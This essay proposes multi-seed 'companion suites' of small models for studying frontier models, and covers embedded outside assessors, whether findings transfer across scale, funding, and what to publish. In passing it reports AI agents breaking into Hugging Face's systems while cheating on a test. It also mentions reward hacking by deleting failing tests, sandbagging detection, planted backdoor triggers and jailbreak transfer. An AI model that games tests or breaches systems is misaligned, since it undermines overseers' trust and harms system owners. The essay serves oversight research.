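On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. On 16 November OpenAI introduced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

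| Company and assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with hardware, office space and internal systems; customer data, privileged information and some architecture details excluded |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | More limited, with approval needed to publish |
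| Anthropic and Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | At an early stage |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of interventions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records |
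| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Embedded researchers, working mainly for OpenAI's own teams |

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure made it easy to hide things.

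OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. It said that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. These terms compare well with those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, before publication.

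#### What has come of it so far

METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. They drew on work that began before the September pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described them as separate from it. They are still the best available guide to what a team with extensive access can add.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR had seen the private version of the report and much of the data behind it, so the disagreement was about how to interpret the evidence. A companion suite would invite the same sort of disagreement, for instance over whether a problem seen in three runs out of ten is due to chance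 or to a fault in the training recipe.

The other assessment had a serious limitation, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

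Redaction could be an even bigger problem for a companion suite, whose purpose is to show how the training recipe affects a model's behavior. If the team found that a particular data mixture made models more deceptive, it might not be able to explain the finding without describing the mixture. It could still publish the number of runs, how much their results varied and the change in the failure rate, provided the company agreed to this before anyone knew the results.

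Current engagements mostly examine models that the developers have already trained. Designing new models would require more access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR argued in October that people running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee doing similar work. Anthropic's rule against sharing some architecture details with METR might prevent METR from writing the configuration for a smaller model. METR could still choose the sizes, seeds and tests and leave the configuration to Anthropic's engineers.

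An outside team also needs enough time to finish the training. A suite trained on 100 tokens per parameter could fit within a four-month stay like Apollo Research's. Training a small model on all of the flagship's text might take longer, so the team would need a longer stay or a right to return.

### An independent institute

A university, non-profit or government institute can train an open proxy without a company's permission. It can publish every run, including the failures, and anyone who doubts a result can download the data and repeat it. Nearly all the findings on seed differences described so far came from models that outsiders trained or could download.

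But the institute would be studying a different training recipe. It would lack the company's private data, which may include licensed books and conversations with users. It could collect similar web pages, but it would not know how the company had filtered or mixed its own data.

Text written by the developer's own models is harder to replace. Companies use earlier models to write training examples for later ones, so a flagship may inherit tendencies from several generations of models. An institute could have an open model write the examples, but the institute's companion models would then pick up that model's tendencies instead. This could be a problem for researchers studying why the flagship flatters people, because the flattery may come from the text that earlier models wrote.

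The reinforcement-learning environments may be the biggest gap. A company's models train on large collections of tasks with their own scoring programs, and the details of those tasks and programs determine which shortcuts earn a reward. If one program accidentally rewards deleting a failing test, the flagship may learn to do that. A proxy trained on other tasks probably would not, so training it with more seeds would not reveal the mistake.

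These gaps may not matter much for some questions. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, a model trained with a different recipe was only a slightly worse guide to which prompts would get past the safeguards than a model trained with the same recipe and a different seed. But recipe mattered much more for how often models failed overall, so a proxy would be a much poorer guide to the flagship's failure rate. All 25 recipes used public text and the same safety training, and a frontier recipe could differ from them far more than they differ from each other.

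Upadhyay and colleagues propose that the developer make an analog model and release it one to three months after the flagship, for independent researchers to study. The researchers would get a model with some connection to the real data, although the developer would need to describe that data only in general terms. The developer would also choose which run to release. If it trained five analogs and released the best-behaved one, outsiders could not tell from the weights.

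### Whether findings carry over to the flagship

If findings carried over easily from one training recipe to another, an institute could do most of the training. If they carried over only from small models trained with the same recipe as the frontier model, the developer would have to be involved. For traits that appear only in very large models, researchers would learn little from a suite of small models, whoever trained it.

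Upadhyay and colleagues are optimistic. Their main evidence is two studies of steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to make a behaviour stronger or weaker. Each study found a steering vector in a small model, converted it for use in a larger model, and tested whether it still worked.

| Small model | Larger model | Size ratio | Result reported |
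|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | Qwen, 1.5B | 3 | A hidden trigger for bad behaviour worked less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100% |
| Qwen, 0.5B | Llama 3, 3B | 6 | The same |
| Llama 3, 1B or 3B | Llama 3, 8B | 8 or 2.7 | Seven vectors worked as well as ones made for the larger model |
| GPT-2 Large, 0.8B | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 2 | Toxicity fell by the same 20–25% as in the smaller model |

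Oozeer and colleagues produced the Qwen results. For the hidden trigger, the translated vectors performed within two percentage points of vectors made for the larger models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, they usually came within 5 to 10 per cent. In the other study, Lee and colleagues found that the numerical tables representing tokens had a very similar structure in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 100,000 random tokens to work out the translation from one model to another. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, both studies together needed less than $80 of processor time per set of experiments.

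 These are useful results, and the step from Qwen to Llama even crossed from one developer's recipe to another's.

However, they stop well short of frontier scale. The biggest jump in the table is eightfold, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. A flagship with 300 billion active parameters would have nearly 38 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter companion model, and 300 times as many as a 1-billion-parameter one. The comparison of token tables did extend to 70 billion parameters, but similar tables do not guarantee similar behaviour.

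The studies also tested something narrower than a companion suite would. They showed that a tool made on one model could work on another after translation, but working out the translation required access to the internals of both. With a closed flagship, the developer or an embedded team could have that access, but an independent institute could not. The studies did not show that a larger model develops the same faults as a smaller one. In the backdoor experiments, for example, researchers planted the fault, so they did not test whether it would arise on its own.

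Upadhyay and colleagues also cite work that used a small model's answers as training labels for GPT-4. That work is relevant to how well a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, which is also a different question from whether the two share a trait.

Their case for larger jumps is theoretical. They argue that as models grow, they come to represent the world in similar ways because they learn from similar data. Small models store several concepts in the same internal direction, while larger ones gradually give each concept its own. Under the proposal's theory, the concepts should remain recognisable throughout. They also argue that abilities improve smoothly with size, and therefore expect a method found at 1 billion parameters to work at 70 billion or even 700 billion.

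Other evidence gives reasons for caution. In DataDecide, some rankings of datasets reversed as models grew, and the study of small models trained on addition showed that a smooth average can conceal sudden changes. Those studies measured knowledge and reasoning, and safety traits may carry over from small models to large ones better or worse than those abilities do.

Some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that small models lack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe could hardly have carried out the attack, so its failure to attempt one would be weak evidence about the flagship. Researchers might instead give the small model a much simpler task with an obvious way to cheat, but they would then have to show that cheating on the simple task predicts cheating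 on the hard one.

Small models do have one advantage for studying scheming. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety*, Greenblatt notes that weaker models are easier to trust, and some experiments need a baseline model that researchers are confident is not working against them. He also suggests looking for abilities that suspiciously level off or decline as models grow, which might mean the larger ones are deliberately underperforming. A suite with several sizes and seeds would suit that test well, because researchers would know how irregular the trend normally is. Greenblatt largely accepts the objection that today's models differ from the ones that would be most dangerous, and he favours methods with a principled reason to work on stronger models.

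The most direct check is to make a prediction from the companion models and then test it on the flagship. An embedded team could record the prediction before anyone runs the test. One success would not prove much, but a record across several flagships and many traits would show which findings carry over. An institute could do this for behaviour visible through a public product, though it would be testing the finished system with its added safeguards.

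### Signs of the wrong operator

If the developer works alone, the published suite should match the plan. Missing seeds, tests that changed after training began, and averages without individual scores suggest that someone chose which results to report. A lack of odd runs is weaker evidence of this, because ten runs can all be normal by chance. The developer should be able to produce the job log and explain every run it left out. If it refuses, outsiders need a role in running the next suite.

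An embedded team can also end up with too little independence. Two warning signs are that the company writes the list of runs while the team only watches, and that the team can state a conclusion but cannot say how many models it is based on. Commercial ties between the team and the company would make either problem worse. Moving the work to an institute would restore independence but lose access to the real training recipe, so it makes more sense to renegotiate the team's terms first.

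The main danger with an open proxy is that it behaves differently from the flagship for reasons nobody can identify. An institute can check for this by comparing its proxies with a model of the same size from the developer, such as a single companion run or a small commercial model. If the institute has ten proxies and the developer's model comes from an equivalent recipe, that model would score outside the proxies' range on about 2 tests in 11 by chance alone. On 20 tests, three or four such scores would therefore be normal. Ten would suggest that the recipes differ in some important way, although scores on related tests tend to fall outside the range together.

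The proxy can still be useful if it differs from the developer's model on some tests. For example, if the two match on which jailbreaks succeed but not on how often they flatter users, the institute can keep using the proxy to study jailbreaks. Research on flattery would have to move inside the company, where someone can change the private data or the reward model and train again.

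## Who pays: developers, governments, philanthropy and chip makers

Renting processors for a companion suite would cost roughly $0.2 million to $1.4 million, unless every small model trains on all of the flagship's text. One award to Ai2 from the US government and Nvidia is worth more than a hundred times as much. The money exists, but each likely funder has reasons to spend it on something else.

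### Why a shared suite attracts too little money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and people who haven't paid can't easily be excluded. Upadhyay and colleagues draw on a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow, who treated invention as a public good. Because others can copy an idea, whoever pays for it gets only part of its value, so private investors spend less on invention than would be best for society. The same applies to analog models, because a researcher who discovers a better safety test on a public model helps every developer, including those that contributed nothing.

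Suppose a suite costs C and is worth bᵢ to organisation i. Building it makes sense for the whole group if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C

but organisation i will pay for it alone only if bᵢ > C. If the suite costs $400,000 and ten organisations would each gain $100,000 from it, the group would gain $1 million, yet no member would pay the full cost. Each would also prefer to let the others pay.

This is a better explanation for the lack of shared suites than for the lack of any suites at all. A frontier developer could train a suite, keep it private and use the results to improve its next model. For a company like OpenAI, with about $50 billion committed to compute in 2026, a private suite could easily be worth $400,000. Sharing it has further drawbacks for the developer, because competitors learn from the results and the public hears about the bad ones.

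Upadhyay and colleagues expect the developer to share in the benefit, since outsiders would find methods that also work on its flagship model. They cite Meta's Llama models, which researchers used in more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies, and write that Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from its paid service. But Llama was a family of full-sized products that many people wanted to use. A set of ten nearly identical small models would attract far fewer users and much less goodwill.

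### Developers

A developer could set aside a fixed share of each frontier run's compute before the run begins. For the hypothetical flagship in the cost estimates, 1 per cent would be about 510,000 H100-hours, enough for the 18-model suite with one long run and post-training. If final runs use a tenth of all research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, that share would be about 0.1 per cent of the total.

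A share has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows with the flagship. If the next frontier run used ten times the compute, the same 1 per cent would allow larger companion models or more seeds without anyone having to negotiate a new budget.

The developer and the suite's users would have to agree on what the percentage applies to. If it covered only pretraining, a developer that moved compute into reinforcement learning would contribute less even as its total spending rose. Counting every stage of the released model's training would avoid this, but outsiders would need an auditor to confirm the total, since developers rarely publish it.

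The company should also state its commitment in processor-hours, with a delivery date, because a promise of $1 million does little for the suite if the company has no spare processors that year. Managers can still cancel the contribution when a product team needs the machines, unless a law requires the company to make it.

A developer that pays for a suite will probably favour questions that help it build better products, such as whether small runs predict the flagship's test scores. It has less reason to pay for ten seeds of a deception experiment that might embarrass it. It could reduce this bias by giving the computing time to an outside team and letting that team choose the experiments.

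Voluntary support can also fade. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, Meta seemed to turn away from Llama, and Mark McQuade, co-founder of the start-up Arcee AI, saw an opening for his company. Researchers who had planned years of work around new Llama models could do nothing about Meta's apparent change of direction.

### Governments

#### The NSF and Nvidia award

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 leads the project, with research teams at four universities. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years, together an average of about $30 million a year.

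NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure that falls between an ordinary grant and a national facility in size. A companion suite is also infrastructure, since most of its value comes from other people's studies. The table compares several versions of the suite with the award. The hours and rental costs are based on the earlier estimates and exclude staff.

| Suite | H100-hours | Rental cost | Share of the $152 million | Time on 64 H100s |
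|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1.5B models, 100 tokens per parameter | 13,000 | $19,000–38,000 | 0.01–0.02% | 8 days |
| 18 models up to 8B, 100 tokens per parameter | 139,000 | $210,000–420,000 | 0.1–0.3% | 3 months |
| The same 18, with one long run and post-training | 480,000 | $0.7–1.4 million | 0.5–0.9% | 10 months |
| 18 models on all the flagship's text | 8.3 million | $12–25 million | 8–16% | 15 years |

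Only the last version would take a noticeable part of the award. The others might be hard to fund on their own, because a project that needs $1 million of processor time could be too small for an infrastructure programme and too open-ended for a grant that must answer one research question. Attaching the suite to a larger project such as OMAI would avoid this.

However, OMAI has its own goals. NSF presents it as part of the White House AI Action Plan and stresses American leadership in science and technology. Its first applications are discovering new materials, predicting protein function, and working on basic weaknesses in language models. A multi-seed suite fits the work on language models, but it would compete for money and staff with projects that could yield a new material or a medical advance.

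Ai2 could train ten seeds of an Olmo model with public money alone, but not companion models of a closed flagship. For those, a government would have to pay either the developer or an outside team that the developer had agreed to admit.

#### Machine time

Governments can also provide computing time. Apertus was trained on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, and Taiwan's national computing centre supported the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues. In the United States, researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource. Britain has its own AI Research Resource, and the EU shares supercomputers through a joint body, EuroHPC.

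Award sizes vary between calls, so a team should first work out how many computing hours it needs. Training ten 1.5-billion-parameter models would take about nine weeks on a single machine with eight H100s, which is a modest request for a national centre. Public machines can also handle much larger jobs, such as the first version of the larger Apertus model, which took about 40 times as much compute as the 18-model suite at 100 tokens per parameter.

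Machine time is less flexible than cash. It can't be used to pay the engineers who adapt the training code to an unfamiliar system, and an award normally ends on a set date whether or not the last run has finished. If the team then moves to different processors, the later runs will differ from the earlier ones in hardware as well as seed. The team can reduce this problem by training all the seeds for one model size on the same machine before starting the next size.

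A developer is also unlikely to copy its private training data to a public supercomputer, so such machines are best suited to open proxies. For a suite that uses the developer's real recipe, a government could help more by paying the salaries of people working inside the company.

### Philanthropy

Charitable foundations can fund work that has no commercial use and serves no particular country. They can also pay for staff, which many equipment donations don't cover. The smallest suite in the table needs less than $40,000 of processor time, so a foundation that already supports a safety researcher could add it for less than the researcher's annual salary.

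A suite is still hard to pitch to a foundation, because much of its value comes from studies that nobody has thought of yet, and a grant committee has to judge the study in front of it. Ai2 trained the DataDecide models to compare datasets, for example, and more than a year later Chang and colleagues used them to study jailbreaks. An application in 2024 could hardly have promised that result. Applicants could instead propose a specific experiment that needs ten seeds and promise to release the models and checkpoints afterwards.

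Some of the money for AI safety also comes from the companies whose models a suite would examine. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, holds a large stake in the company, so findings that hurt OpenAI could reduce the foundation's wealth. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines public money with contributions from companies and charities. Either could still be a good funder for a suite, but the grant agreement should leave decisions about models, tests and publication to the researchers, especially if the suite is for a contributor's model.

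### Chip makers

Private investors have shown little interest in open models, and a companion suite has even less chance of earning money. Arcee trained an open-weight model called Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia processors in 33 days, with a budget of about $20 million. Joe Floyd, who invested in Arcee, told the Wall Street Journal that other investors had repeatedly refused because the company's success might hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

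Chip makers have an incentive to support open models, since everyone who trains or runs one needs processors. Mint describes Nvidia as one of the largest backers of open-weight companies, with big investments in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia also builds its own open models. AMD trained Instella-MoE, and Google lends chips to Marin.

These companies also want to show what their hardware can do. A large new model is a better advertisement than the tenth copy of a small one, which may be part of the reason AMD trained Instella-MoE once. Nvidia has a political interest too. In July 2026 it signed an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. If researchers used a suite funded by Nvidia and found that a common open recipe often produced dangerous models, the result would go against the company's position, so they would need a guaranteed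 right to publish it.

Gifts from technology companies can also be tied to a particular project. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 presumably can't spend that money on language models.

The dollar value of donated computing can be misleading because hourly prices vary. Credits of $1.8 million would almost exactly cover the 139,000 hours for the 18-model suite at the Amazon price in the analog-model proposal, but would cover them at least four times over at the rental prices in the table. A suite's organisers should therefore ask for a number of hours on a named type of processor.

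### Ai2 in 2026

Ai2 has trained more of the open suites than any other group in this comparison, and in 2026 its main backer changed how it gives money. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the institute in 2014, and his company Vulcan and later his estate funded it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation based on Allen's instructions.

In March the Seattle news site GeekWire reported that the fund was moving from a general annual grant to funding for which Ai2 would have to submit proposals. GeekWire's unnamed sources expected future money to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

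The institute had already announced, on 12 March, that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and its chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, were leaving. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at a scale where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

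Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-leader of OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's work on models that handle images. In May GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. That was only about 5 per cent of Ai2's roughly 200 staff, but the group included many of the people who knew how to train its largest models.

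Nathan Lambert, who had organised much of Ai2's post-training work, had also left by early June. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he describes the institute's best work as research infrastructure, because public recipes let many other researchers ask questions that Ai2 could never answer alone. He writes that scientists struggle to find support for public-good work, and that fully open post-training methods are about as far behind companies' methods as they have ever been.

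Hilf said in March that Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes and that the $152 million project would continue. GeekWire's sources said the fund's new approach helped explain the departures, but Microsoft could also offer far more computing power, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. Still, a secure budget for that year was not enough to keep the team together when its members could expect less support for their kind of work later.

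The changes also cast doubt on whether Ai2 would keep training language models from scratch, but its new leaders said that it would. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, called open models "fundamental" to its work in an interview that Ai2 published on 1 May. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who had returned to lead its research, included large-scale pretraining in his plans when Ai2 announced its new computing cluster on 7 May. The NSF and Nvidia money had paid for the cluster, near Austin, Texas, which GeekWire described as the first big milestone of the OMAI project.

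Many of the institute's main announcements since then have been about subjects other than language models. Ai2's monthly newsletter headlines covered a model for robots in June; in July, a model that predicts how objects will move; in September, a medical partnership; and in November, climate modelling. Ai2 also continued to work on language models. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models. It released Olmicro on 30 November and, a day later, a 4-billion-parameter research agent, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as fully open.

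Ai2 trained all five Olmicro models from scratch, but that doesn't show it can still train at its earlier scale. By the 6ND formula, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 13 times as much compute as pretraining the largest Olmicro model. Ai2 made Olmicro small on purpose, so the difference is not evidence of decline, and the new training software suggests that Ai2 wants to support larger runs again.

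The cluster came online less than two months after the chief executive left. Two other funders had committed the money for five years, so a change of plan at the Allen fund could not stop it. The staff had less protection. A companion suite's funders should guarantee salaries for as long as they guarantee the machines, because replacing an engineer who knows the recipe may take longer than finding more processors.

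### One payer, several payers or gifts in kind

A single payer can act fastest. A developer that pays for its own suite needs no outside agreement and can start while the flagship's data and code are still in use. But the suite ends if the developer changes its mind. A single foundation would be more independent of the developer, though Ai2's experience shows that a foundation's priorities can change too.

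A suite with several funders can more easily survive the loss of one, although a small suite has little to spare. If five organisations split the cost of the 18-model suite equally and one withdraws, the suite loses 20 per cent of its budget. Cutting one of the three largest runs, which accounts for 26 per cent of the pretraining compute, would cover the gap but leave only two seeds at the most important size. To avoid this, the group could hold enough in reserve for one large run, roughly $55,000 to $110,000 at 100 tokens per parameter.

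Pooling can also help solve the public-good problem. In the earlier example, the ten organisations could each pledge $40,000 on condition that all the others did the same, and each would get something worth $100,000 to it. But the condition may not be believable. If one organisation refused, the other nine could still build the suite for about $44,000 each, well below its value to them, so every member has some reason to hold out. Restricting early access to those who paid would give organisations a stronger reason to join, but would delay research by everyone else.

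Several funders take longer to agree than one, and they may disagree about whose recipe to study first. A developer could reasonably object to paying for an investigation of its own model while its competitors only read the results. Starting with companion suites for two or three developers' older flagship models would spread this discomfort more evenly but cost two or three times as much.

Gifts in kind work well for parts of the suite that any supplier could provide, and storage is the easiest of these. In August, Hugging Face roughly tripled the storage it gives Ai2, to nearly two petabytes, and lifted its usual download limits, according to Ai2 (2026). If each of the 18 models had 56 checkpoints, stored at two bytes per parameter, the whole suite would take about 5.5 terabytes, or 0.3 per cent of that space. Saving the optimiser state as well would take several times more space but still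 be a small request.

Donated processors are harder to replace than donated storage. If a chip maker withdraws its machines halfway through training, the team has to finish on other hardware or start again, whereas someone can copy the files elsewhere if a host stops offering free space. So the donor should guarantee enough processor hours to train every seed at a given model size before the first run starts.

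The payers could also divide the costs by type. The developer would supply the processor-hours, since only its own machines are likely to hold the real data. A government or foundation would pay the people who choose and analyse the runs, so that the company they study does not control their salaries. A team of four at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, about the same as the processor time for the version with post-training at the higher rental price. Neither side could complete the suite alone. The developer could still block it by refusing access, but could not end the outside team's funding because it disliked the results.

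## What to share and with whom

The owner of a companion suite can publish some parts and keep others private. To study the effects of chance, researchers mainly need the weights and scores of every run, which reveal less about a company's methods than the training data, the data order or the rule for adapting the recipe to each model size. Small models probably add little to the dangerous abilities of models that anyone can already download, so the main reasons for withholding parts are commercial and legal.

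### What each part reveals

#### Final weights

A researcher who has a model's final weights can run new tests on it, study its internal calculations and train it further, as Chang and colleagues did with DataDecide's base models.

Weights also reveal the architecture, since running a model requires knowing how its layers fit together. Anthropic withholds some architecture details even from METR's embedded staff, so it might have to relax that policy before publishing companion weights.

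Models can also repeat passages they have memorised, including personal information and copyrighted text. Xu and colleagues removed personal information from the data for Apertus and used a training method that limits word-for-word memorisation. A companion suite can use such protections only if the frontier run used them too, because otherwise the recipes would differ.

#### Intermediate checkpoints

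A series of checkpoints shows when a trait appeared, and may also reveal when the developer changed the data mixture, because changing the mixture changes the text the model writes.

The developer has to decide whether to include the optimiser state, which someone needs to resume training exactly where it stopped. For the larger Apertus model, Xu and colleagues report that a checkpoint takes about 1.2 terabytes with the optimiser state and 132 gigabytes without it. They kept the state only at the end of each training phase. If the 18-model suite from the cost estimates did the same for three phases, those full checkpoints would take about 2.7 terabytes.

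#### Logs and data order

A training log records the loss, the learning rate and any interruptions. Researchers can use it to find loss spikes and to verify that a checkpoint came from the stated run. But logs from models of several sizes show competitors how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The developer could instead publish how far each run's loss is from the average across seeds of the same size, which would still show a spike in one run. This method hides less if the weights are public, because anyone can then measure the models' loss on public text.

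The data order lists which documents went into each batch. Together with the checkpoints, it lets researchers test whether a model learned something from a passage it had just seen. Even if the list contained only document codes and their sources, with no text, a competitor could count the codes to work out the exact mixture, the number of repeats and when each source entered training.

#### The data

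Outsiders who had the training text could search for the origin of a trait, check whether test questions had leaked into the data, and train more seeds. The text is also the hardest part to release. A company may have no right to share licensed books or its users' conversations, and its choice of text may be one of its most valuable secrets.

Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem with Apertus by using only openly available datasets, and users get third-party data from the original providers. The team also respected website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for text collected before the request. A developer that published the text could not apply later requests to copies others had already downloaded.

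A closed developer could still publish a general description of its training data. The Apertus team filled in the European Commission's template for a public summary of training content, which gives readers an overview of the data without releasing any of it.

#### Code

Code that loads a model and scores its answers is worth little to a competitor because it reveals hardly anything beyond the architecture, and sharing it helps everyone measure the same thing. The scaling rule and optimiser settings are more sensitive because somebody could pass them on in a few sentences, as Apollo Research says of algorithms and architectures. The post-training code may include reinforcement-learning environments that a competitor could reuse directly.

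#### Measured results

Outsiders can see from average scores how much the runs differ overall. They need results for each question and each run to learn whether the runs fail on the same questions. Publishing these results takes little space and reveals little about the training recipe, but it can expose prompts that get past the safeguards.

Chang and colleagues found a practical compromise by publishing their judge's labels but not the responses. The labels identify each prompt by a code and its source, and other researchers can use them to compare models without seeing any harmful answers. Xu and colleagues were more cautious about their manual tests for serious misuse. They withheld the test criteria, which could help someone planning harm, but offer the review report on request.

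### How much outsiders can infer about the data

A developer might worry that publishing weights would reveal its data mixture. Outsiders can already estimate the broad proportions, and they may not need the weights to do so. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimated these proportions from text that the models wrote.

They first trained a classifier to sort text into categories such as web pages, code and books, and measured how often it confused one category with another. They then had the target model write text in response to neutral prompts and ran the classifier on it. Finally, they corrected for the classifier's measured errors. Let Cᵢⱼ be the average probability the classifier gives to category j when the text comes from category i, and let p̄ be its average output on the model's text. The estimated mixture is the set of non-negative shares π, summing to one, that brings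 Cᵀπ closest to p̄.

To score an estimate π̂ against the true mixture α, the team used

overlap = 1 − ½ × (|α₁ − π̂₁| + … + |α_K − π̂_K|)

where K is the number of categories. The overlap was 94 per cent for the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with six broad categories. It fell to between 62 and 66 per cent for three models trained on the Pile, with 17 categories, and to 30 per cent for a programming model with 87 computer languages.

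The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because most training text comes from the web. Guessing that the mixture was entirely web pages would have scored 81 per cent. The table's last column gives the score for that guess, calculated from the true mixtures that Luo and colleagues list.

| Model | Web pages, true and estimated | Books, true and estimated | Overlap of the estimate | Overlap of guessing "all web" |
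|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 81.1% and 84.0% | 0.2% and 0.9% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 95.5% and 85.0% | 1.5% and 2.0% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.9% and 75.4% | 12.6% and 3.4% | 86.4% | 76.9% |

For OLMo 2, the simple guess is more accurate than the method. For Olmo 3, the method gets the share of web pages nearly right but misses most of the books. The books are the more unusual choice, and a competitor would rather know about them than about the web pages.

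The method also needs a list of categories in advance, and it works badly when the categories are similar. C4 is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. When Luo and colleagues treated the two as separate categories, the overlap for Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 95 to 42 per cent. The method would be poor at detecting how a developer filters its web pages, which is one of the things a developer most wants to protect.

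It did better with a kind of text the team knew to look for. When they trained small models on data containing 5, 10 or 20 per cent toxic text, it estimated 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent. An auditor could use it to check a developer's claim to have removed some kind of text, although an error of two or three points is too large for detecting small amounts.

A companion suite may reveal more about the pretraining data mixture than the flagship product does. The method for inferring it assumes that a model generates different kinds of text in roughly the same proportions as its pretraining data, and Luo and colleagues warn that post-training can distort those proportions. Companies usually sell access to post-trained models, whereas a suite would include base models. Keeping the weights private would not help much if outsiders could still generate text from the base models.

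Checkpoints add information about timing. Estimates for LLM360's Amber model swung widely in the middle of training, and Luo and colleagues suggest that its developers may have changed the data in stages. Estimates for OLMo were steadier. For both models, errors fell sharply near the end of training, so estimates from early checkpoints are less reliable.

Two other methods estimate a data mixture from parts that a developer might not consider sensitive. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one that needs only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a small sample of text from each possible source. It recovers the mixture used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's own. *WARP* (2026) estimates the fine-tuning mixture from the finished weights by merging models to simulate the missing steps of training. Published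 checkpoints would presumably make this easier, since they are real steps from the same run.

A developer that publishes companion weights should therefore assume competitors can work out roughly how much of its data is code or web text. This is a modest loss compared with publishing the data order, which would give them exact figures.

### Why a recipe and a seed cannot replace checkpoints

Publishing the recipe and seeds of every run takes almost no storage, and in principle others could then train the models themselves. One project at Meta suggests how this works in practice. *Physics of Language Models* describes 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained there. Only the weights of 16 Transformers, the standard design for language models, were cleared for release. For the other 48 models, which use alternative designs that keep a running memory of the text,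 the public has the recipes, code, test results and training curves but no weights.

Anyone who wants to study those 48 models has to train them again. Allen-Zhu estimates that each 8-billion-parameter run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and costs roughly $100,000. Twelve of the 48 runs are that size, so retraining those alone would cost about $1.2 million.

The new models would also differ from the originals, because even runs with the same seed diverge. A rerun is still useful for estimating the recipe's average score, since it adds a fresh sample. But it can't settle a dispute about one of the originals, such as why it failed on a certain prompt or what happened during its loss spike.

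Allen-Zhu's training data is at least public. Outsiders could not do the rerun without a frontier developer's private data, whatever their budget. The seeds and settings are worth publishing as documentation, but the developer also has to keep the checkpoints and give researchers some way to use them.

### Levels of access

Outsiders' access can range from a published table of results to their own copy of everything. The levels below are ordered from most restricted to most open.

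| Level | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
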